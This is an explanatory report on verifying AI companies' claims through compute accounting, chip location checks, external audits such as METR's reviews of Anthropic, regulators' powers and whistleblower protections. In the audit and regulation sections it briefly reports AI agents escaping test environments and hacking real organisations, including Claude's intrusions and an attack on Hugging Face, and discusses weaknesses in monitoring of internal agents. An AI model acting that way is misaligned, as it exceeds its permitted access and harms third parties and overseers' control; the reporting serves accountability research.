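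The team hasn't built the device yet. A simulation written in Python handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans headers at the higher speed, which makes the gap less worrying, and the team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The design doesn't cover signals sent by radio or through the power lines, so inspectors would still have to make sure that none leave that way.

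### Power meters and random reruns

A power meter measures the chips' total electricity use independently of the operator's records. If the declared jobs should have used only half of that total, the operator needs to account for the rest. Meters are ordinary equipment, but converting electricity into operations is difficult for the reasons above. If the conversion could be wrong by 10%, a meter accurate to 1% is of little help in finding an undeclared 5% of the computing.

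The total also means little if the declared jobs are fictitious. To test them, the verifier can rerun random pieces on a computer it trusts. Methods such as DiFR have done this successfully with answers from open models. The trusted clusters that states would need for large training runs are still only a proposal. Baker and colleagues also want tests for code and data that an operator has designed to fool a partial rerun. If the verifier reruns 1% of a training job and finds no error, the arithmetic was probably correct, but the operator could have padded the job with useless steps to account for hours it spent on something else.

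### Training, serving and purpose

Traffic can help distinguish training from serving customers. In the example with 200,000 chips, about 400 million tokens leave every second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token carries around 200 bytes of formatting when a provider sends answers token by token, so the cluster sends out roughly 80 gigabytes a second. A cluster that trains a model can run for weeks and send out almost nothing. During training, the chips also constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, which taps between the chips could record.

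The distinction between training and serving is getting less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model generates a huge number of answers and learns from the ones that score well, which makes much of the training look like serving. A company's own AI agents may also generate billions of tokens that never leave the company. A receipt that recorded whether a job had changed any weights would be better evidence of training than the amount of traffic.

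Accounting for computing power reveals little about what it was used for. Helping a customer return a sofa takes the same computation as summarising an intercepted phone call of the same length. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their hardware could confine a model to known civilian data centres, but a military customer can use a civilian data centre over the internet. To find out what the work was for, a person or program has to examine the text, which reduces the privacy that hashes and receipts protect.

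### Finding the chips

The sum for the data centre began with 10,000 chips, and somebody has to confirm that number. One proposal is a central registry of chips, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining with software that checks where the chips are. The registry would list where each chip should be, and the software would show which ones had moved or stopped responding. A chip that stopped responding might be broken, in storage or smuggled, so somebody would still have to go and look.

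The most promising way to check a chip's location is to measure delay. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Singapore unless somebody has extracted its signing key and installed it on a computer in Singapore.

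Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared this method with alternatives including GPS, video and mail-in inspections, and inventory software. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios in a cost model, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, though this has not been backed by a trial with real smugglers. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

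Location checks are the only part of compute accounting already in wide use. NVIDIA says its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool judges location from server data and signal delays. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date, and that the signed reports the tool relies on work only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

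Many chips are already missing from any list that American officials could check. One estimate cited by Tavenner is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, the equivalent of 45 data centres like the one above. The estimate is very uncertain because it has to guess how much smuggling nobody detected. Next to numbers like these, a 5% gap in one known data centre is a detail. (China could declare smuggled chips under a treaty, since they are hidden from Washington and not necessarily from Beijing, but it would need a good reason to.)

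Hidden chips leave traces. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These methods can find a smuggling ring but can't show that there are no others.

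### American law on chips abroad

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced chips that leave the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". Pings or periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first. The objection is sound, and the department could meet it by making visits random or giving very short notice.

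The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that they could meet them, according to Foster. He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't comment, but the company's announcement about neoclouds two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

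On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the defence bill's text.

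Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other places. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the aim is to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

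A location check can't enforce this rule, because someone can break it while the chip stays where it should be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. To tell which, officials need customer records that the data centre itself supplies.

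### Secrets, delays and control

A device that sees everything a chip does could also be used to steal all of that data. To guard against this, the designers let very little information out. Cankaya and colleagues' design releases hashes, and Petrie and colleagues' releases general claims. This is a good solution for routine monitoring, but the checks require the operator to keep its traffic and send samples of the original data to a secure facility, which then becomes an obvious target for spies.

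Another fair criticism is that the best hardware is years away. Petrie and colleagues expect demand for better model security, along with export controls, to fund much of the development. That may be optimistic, because Intel and AMD still treat physical attacks as outside the scope of their products. Baker and colleagues point to devices that states could add to existing chips and, in the meantime, to interviews and whistleblower programmes.

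A tool for verifying an agreement can also serve a single government. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve foreign buyers' trust in American technology. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that pings protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. It also argues that pings would let American companies export more, because officials could approve sales they now have to treat as risky. A ping does reveal much less than a record of the chip's work, but the reply doesn't cover the more powerful hardware, which could refuse to run forbidden jobs.

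Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design for inspection and let a group of states set the rules together. They would also make it impossible to trigger the self-destruct mechanism remotely. Baker and colleagues similarly want several parties to approve any enforcement. Yet Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless it installs an official update about every three months. Whoever issues the updates could then shut down another country's data centres by withholding one, so states would have to agree on who controls the updates before installing the hardware.

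## Auditors and regulators with access to the inside

Meters and hashes can show how much computing a company did, but not what it was trying to achieve. Someone who can read the company's internal messages and question its staff has a better chance of finding out.

Access also helps auditors check whether a company follows its own rules. Suppose a provider promises that its staff read customers' conversations only to investigate abuse, and only with a manager's approval. An auditor can take last year's log of who opened conversations, pick 100 entries at random and ask for the approval behind each one. If 3% of all entries lack an approval, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can also ask an engineer to try opening a test conversation without approval. Asking support staff where else they would look for a customer's text may reveal copies that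 no log covers.

Intentions are harder to establish, but internal documents help. A customer can show by testing that a model's answers got worse in August. Emails and meeting notes from that month could show whether a bug was responsible or managers had decided to save money. Unlike a customer, an auditor could use such records to investigate Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand.

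Customers also can't test a model that a company uses only internally. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot assessment of such use with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents working inside these companies.

Sometimes a company finds a problem because it has to hand material over. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.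 The omission was apparently accidental, and an outsider who received only the results of the first search could not have known about it.

### Four levels of assurance

In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party rigorously checks developers' claims about safety and security and judges their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor relies on deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" means systems no more than a year behind the best.

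They want auditors to examine the whole company, not only its models. A model can pass every test and still do harm if somebody steals it or if the company uses it carelessly on its own computers. Auditors should look at training processes, governance records and how the company allocates computing power, and should interview staff. The audits would cover the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security (including theft of user data) and social harms such as addiction to AI.

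Because audits differ in how much they can establish, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's own statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
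| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Greater confidence across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access | Ruling out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The last row matters most to anyone who suspects a company of lying. An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can find mistakes, broken procedures and careless lies, but can't rule out that the company has hidden something important. For example, either audit could miss a second, undisclosed copy of customers' prompts.

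Brundage and colleagues make eight recommendations. Funders should pay for independent reviews of audit quality, and governments should set up an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. An accreditation programme and legal protection for good-faith auditors and researchers would help the field grow. Governments could increase demand by requiring audits when they buy AI and by settling quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks. The last two are to fund research that would make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible, and to pilot both.

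Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI or might be hired to do so, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. They would benefit from rules that require audits, but they also know better than most people what current assessments miss.

### The industry's narrower version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, describes a more limited role for outsiders. Assessors can confirm a developer's own evaluations, test a model with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. For example, if a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous ability, an assessor might rerun the test and find that slightly different prompts change the result.

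In this account, developers bring in assessors "where appropriate" and at the times and depths that suit the test. The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal safety work and do not replace it, and its report does not cover broader auditing or regulatory compliance. It differs from Brundage and colleagues mainly on who decides what to examine. Their auditor can follow a problem from the model to the security team to the board, while the Forum's assessor mostly answers a question the developer has asked, and in the third role essentially provides extra labor.

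The Forum acknowledges that repeating a full set of evaluations takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible if it would reveal trade secrets. It adds that assessors who review only documents learn how the developer designed its safeguards, which may not be how the safeguards work in practice.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports shows what access can add. In these reports, the company assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The 186-page report from August 2026 has a section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

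Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be affecting a model's behaviour everywhere without Anthropic knowing. A third is that the company would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about. The claims partly support each other, so the rating could still be right even if one of them is wrong.

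Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

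If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, a more capable successor may not be safe. Good safeguards would have been a better reason for agreeing, since some of them might work on the successor too.

The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and they still can't see those examples.

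But METR did not test the monitoring, so its review has the weakness that the Frontier Model Forum describes. According to the blog post, Anthropic disclosed in the same risk report a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. Anyone who reviewed the company's documents during those months would probably still have read that the classifier was in place.

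OpenAI gave Rein and Kaufman deep access, and they found weaknesses in how the company monitors its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had much more access for its assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its risk report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would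 have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so a verifier who checked only its accuracy would have found little to object to. But the statement left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

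Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might speed up its competitors. That worry is reasonable, because an explanation of how one laboratory doubled its speed could help others do the same. METR was free to disclose that the redactions had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

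### How independent is METR?

METR's access and Anthropic's control over the text have varied a lot. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, under an unpaid agreement. In October, a new arrangement gave six METR staff access similar to that of Anthropic employees. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) sets out the terms.

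| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and 10 business days of testing | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it; made no redactions |
| Assessment of research speed | The private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact any non-public information, and did |
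| Team inside Anthropic | Internal tools, with company laptops and office space | No veto; redactions only in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture |

Under the new terms, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR staff with such ties, that METR has too few people, and that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, although a bank can't send its supervisor away.

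METR's record counts against the charge that it is too friendly with developers to criticise them. In May, METR (2026) wrote of an earlier Anthropic risk report that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and its autumn reviews were also unflattering. PwC's assessments of Facebook contained no comparable criticism. Still, readers can't tell from published criticism what an evaluator chose to leave out. Working unpaid also doesn't make METR fully independent, because an evaluator of frontier models needs access almost as much as money.

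Anthropic announced the new terms a month after Gyges wrote. They address the veto but leave the arrangement voluntary, so the objection about authority still applies. Even so, METR has given the public information about Anthropic's evidence that nobody else outside the company could have provided.

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from an AI company. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit. Even with these protections, auditors would need a law to give them the power to enter a company that refuses.

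### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission gained such powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

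Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access or giving misleading answers, while voluntary evaluators like METR can neither compel access nor impose fines.

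The Commission may soon use it. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could reply that the tests lost their protection when the agents reached real companies. But nobody intended the agents to do that, and a court might decide that testing counts as real-world only if it is deliberate.

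The Act's duties for model providers also leave out many of the claims that customers care about. A broken promise to delete prompts would mostly be a matter for data protection authorities. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

### The FTC's subpoenas

The FTC is relying on its older power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

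Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

Testimony can provide evidence of intent that no technical method can. FTC lawyers can ask an executive under oath what the company knew when it published a statement, then compare the answer with the company's emails.

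To win a case, the FTC has to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive, which is hard when a company has promised little. The FTC also generally keeps the evidence from its investigations confidential, so customers may learn very little unless it brings or settles a case.

### New York's bill on outside verifiers

The New York State Assembly bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require large frontier developers to hire an outside verifier every year. It builds on a 2026 state law on these developers and their "frontier AI frameworks", the companies' own rules for managing catastrophic risk. The verifier would report whether the developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions to published documents were lawful, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings. The check on public statements might well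 have covered one like "not yet by a factor of 2".

The verifier would get unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the job. It would publish a summary within 60 days of completing its report, and the attorney general could read the full version. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for the largest AI companies.

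The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, but couldn't make the payment depend on the result, and neither could have a financial stake in the other. From 2029, the developer would have to choose a verifier accredited by the state. The state could also temporarily bar the verifier's employees from taking jobs with frontier developers. This is stricter than the arrangement between Facebook and PwC, but a developer could still look for the most lenient accredited verifier.

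The bill covers whether a developer follows a framework it wrote itself, so a vague framework would be easy to satisfy. The verifier would have to point out where the framework needed more detail, which helps a little. The bill would cover claims about user data or about which model answers a customer only if they related to catastrophic risk.

The bill is still a proposal. The Assembly referred it to its Committee on Science and Technology on 29 July 2026, the day it was introduced. If it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year term ends in December, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

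### Secrets, scarce experts and outdated reports

Companies have several reasons for limiting access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about training and computing power, are commercially sensitive. An auditor who works for several laboratories could also carry secrets from one to another, even unintentionally. An auditor who checks whether staff read private conversations will probably have to read a few of them.

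Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already let financial auditors and potential buyers see sensitive information under similar controls. They also suggest letting an AI system analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive for even these auditors to read. The auditor would then need a reason to trust the AI's output, especially if the audited company had supplied the AI. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full one.

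More access won't help if too few people can use it. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which will add people.

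The shortage makes independence harder. Many of the people who understand how a laboratory trains its models have worked at one or have friends who do. A long waiting period between jobs would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also temporarily keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. METR's reviewers in October, for example, were judging a risk report that covered the period up to July. An annual audit, as in the New York bill, could miss several generations of models. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically study slow-changing matters such as governance, return after a major release or a serious incident,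 and use software to monitor the parts that change every day.

Hardware attestation could help reveal when a provider changes its code after an audit. If the audit report included the measurement (a cryptographic hash) of the code the auditors examined, customers' software could detect the change the day the provider loaded different code. But attestation wouldn't detect a manager who starts approving every request to read customers' conversations without review, so an auditor would have to return and check another 100 entries from the log.

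## Whistleblowers and the channels open to them

If an engineer turns off logging for one database, an auditor who samples the log won't notice, but a few colleagues may know. Insiders like them can reveal that a record is false or incomplete when checks on the record itself can't. A former Cambridge Analytica employee helped journalists show that the company still had Facebook data it had certified as destroyed.

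### One report, step by step

Suppose an engineer at an AI provider in California learns that a training run included business customers' chats, although the company had promised not to train on them.

The engineer has seen the list of files that went into the run, and one folder on it contains the chats. This is good evidence that the company used the chats, but some of the customers may have opted in. Someone on the contracts team would know whether they had.

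The engineer could tell a manager, an internal hotline, a regulator or a journalist. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from various industries. Half of them first reported the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80% of their final reports went to outsiders.

Taking evidence is risky, because the file list is confidential and the chats contain other people's private information. The engineer may not need to take either, because writing down the folder's name, the date and the number of the training run is enough for a regulator to know exactly what to demand. The engineer could also record the file list's hash, so that the regulator can detect any later change to the list. If the engineer's report has to reveal a trade secret, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people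 who disclose one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not if they send the same document to a newspaper.

A manager can stop a training run, and a regulator can demand emails and question executives. A journalist can do none of these things but can publish the story, and press coverage has often prompted regulators to investigate.

The engineer also has to consider retaliation. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, of whom between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range reflects cases with missing information) and four received death threats. Famous cases may involve more retaliation than ordinary ones, and the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so the engineer can't use these figures to estimate how likely retaliation is.

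### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker called "Mudge", became Twitter's head of security in November 2020. Parag Agrawal, the company's new chief executive, fired him in January 2022. That July, Zatko filed a complaint of more than 200 pages, according to Fortune (2022). The Associated Press reported that he sent complaints to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department.

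His most serious claims concerned the FTC's 2011 order against Twitter. Hackers had taken control of Twitter's systems at least twice before the order, as Senator Markey's office recounted in a letter to regulators, and the FTC had required the company to set up a comprehensive security programme. Zatko alleged that Twitter had falsely claimed to have a strong security plan. He also accused it of deliberately misleading regulators about how it handled user data, according to KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?*

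Twitter's former head of security alleged, among other things, that about half of the company's employees had access to sensitive user data, as Popular Science's *Whistleblower claims Twitter is lying about user privacy, bots, security, and more* reported. His job put him in a good position to know. Users had no way to find out, and the outside assessors who had reviewed Twitter's security every two years had told the public nothing like it. A regulator could test the figure by demanding a list of accounts with access and comparing it with the payroll.

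Twitter said the complaint was full of inaccuracies and lacked important context. It also said it had fired Zatko for "poor performance and leadership", according to The Trusted Professional, while Zatko said he was fired after warning board members that user data was less well protected than they had been told. Both explanations could be partly true. Even if Zatko was a bad manager with a grudge, the number of employees with access would be the same.

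The complaint had little visible effect on Twitter's security practices. It gave Elon Musk a new argument in his effort to get out of buying the company, but he completed the purchase that October. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty based on Zatko's claims. In 2026, X (formerly Twitter) asked the FTC to set aside the order as an "outdated encumbrance". McNamara argues in *Twitter Whistleblower Exposes FTC's Ineffective Efforts to Protect User Data* that the case raises doubts about whether the FTC can monitor compliance with its orders. Even when a senior insider files a detailed report, the public evidently may never learn whether it was right.

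### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against such agreements. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

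These agreements also make it harder for outsiders to interpret silence. If 50 people leave a company and none criticises it, that is mildly reassuring, unless all 50 would have lost their shares by speaking.

OpenAI then published its whistleblowing policy. For some time it was the only major AI company to have done so, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders. Other companies still use such agreements. Meta has enforced one against a former employee and argues that she signed it voluntarily, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

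### AI cases in 2025 and 2026

The same review describes a July 2025 leak from xAI, Musk's AI company. Internal documents showed that xAI had asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its Grok model. The consent forms gave the company "perpetual" rights to the data. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this by testing Grok.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026. Kim claims that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. xAI did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). In the lawsuit, Kim says he had warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law. That wording is probably deliberate, because California's general whistleblower law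 protects reports of illegal conduct rather than of danger.

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal like this was retaliation.

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking clear policies on sensitive information and denied that the firings were about speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR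 was his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that Balesni said he was told he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations.

OpenAI has given few details, and it may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets. But auditors depend on employees to answer questions frankly, and the firings could make them more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds. Even an auditor with full access to documents would learn less if employees were afraid to suggest which ones to read.

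### Which laws would protect the engineer

| Law | What the report must concern | Would it protect the engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | A violation of any law | Probably, if the report goes to the company or a government agency |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Almost certainly not |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | A breach of EU law in listed areas, including privacy | Probably, if the engineer works in the EU |
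| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A violation of federal law involving AI, or a serious danger | Probably, but it is still a bill |
| SEC whistleblower programme | A violation of securities law | Only if the company also misled investors |

California's best protection for the engineer is a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's labour code. It covers public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either internally or to a government agency, as LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) explains. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and breaking a promise about customers' data is probably an illegal deception. The section doesn't offer the same protection for going to the press, which is how the Cambridge Analytica story came out.

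SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026, but only if they report a violation of SB 53 itself or a danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Training on private chats would not normally cause harm on that scale. Reports of such a danger are also protected only if they come from "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Tech Policy Press criticised this definition as narrow, and an engineer who prepares training data may not qualify. Covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company.

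SB 53 bans contracts that would stop covered employees from making these reports, according to the statute on FindLaw. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and an employee who successfully sues over a violation can recover legal fees, according to the California Legislature. These are improvements for someone who finds, for example, that a company has hidden a model's ability to help make a biological weapon.

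If the engineer worked in Dublin, the EU's Whistleblower Directive would cover the report, because it applies to breaches of EU law in listed areas, including privacy and personal data. The directive also covers contractors, and it requires an employer that punishes a whistleblower to show that it had another reason. An American employee usually has to do more to link a dismissal to a report.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office had already opened an online tool for such reports, but until that date confidentiality was whistleblowers' main protection, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Whistleblowers can answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to the Law Society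 of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. This is useful because the first report often leaves out something an investigator needs.

The engineer would normally complain to a data protection authority. However, the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, so if the company's summary did not mention user data, the engineer could report that to the AI Office as well.

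The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more than SB 53, including violations of federal law during the development or use of AI. Deceiving customers about their data can violate the FTC Act, so the engineer would probably qualify. The bill would also cover a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids it, and would prevent companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

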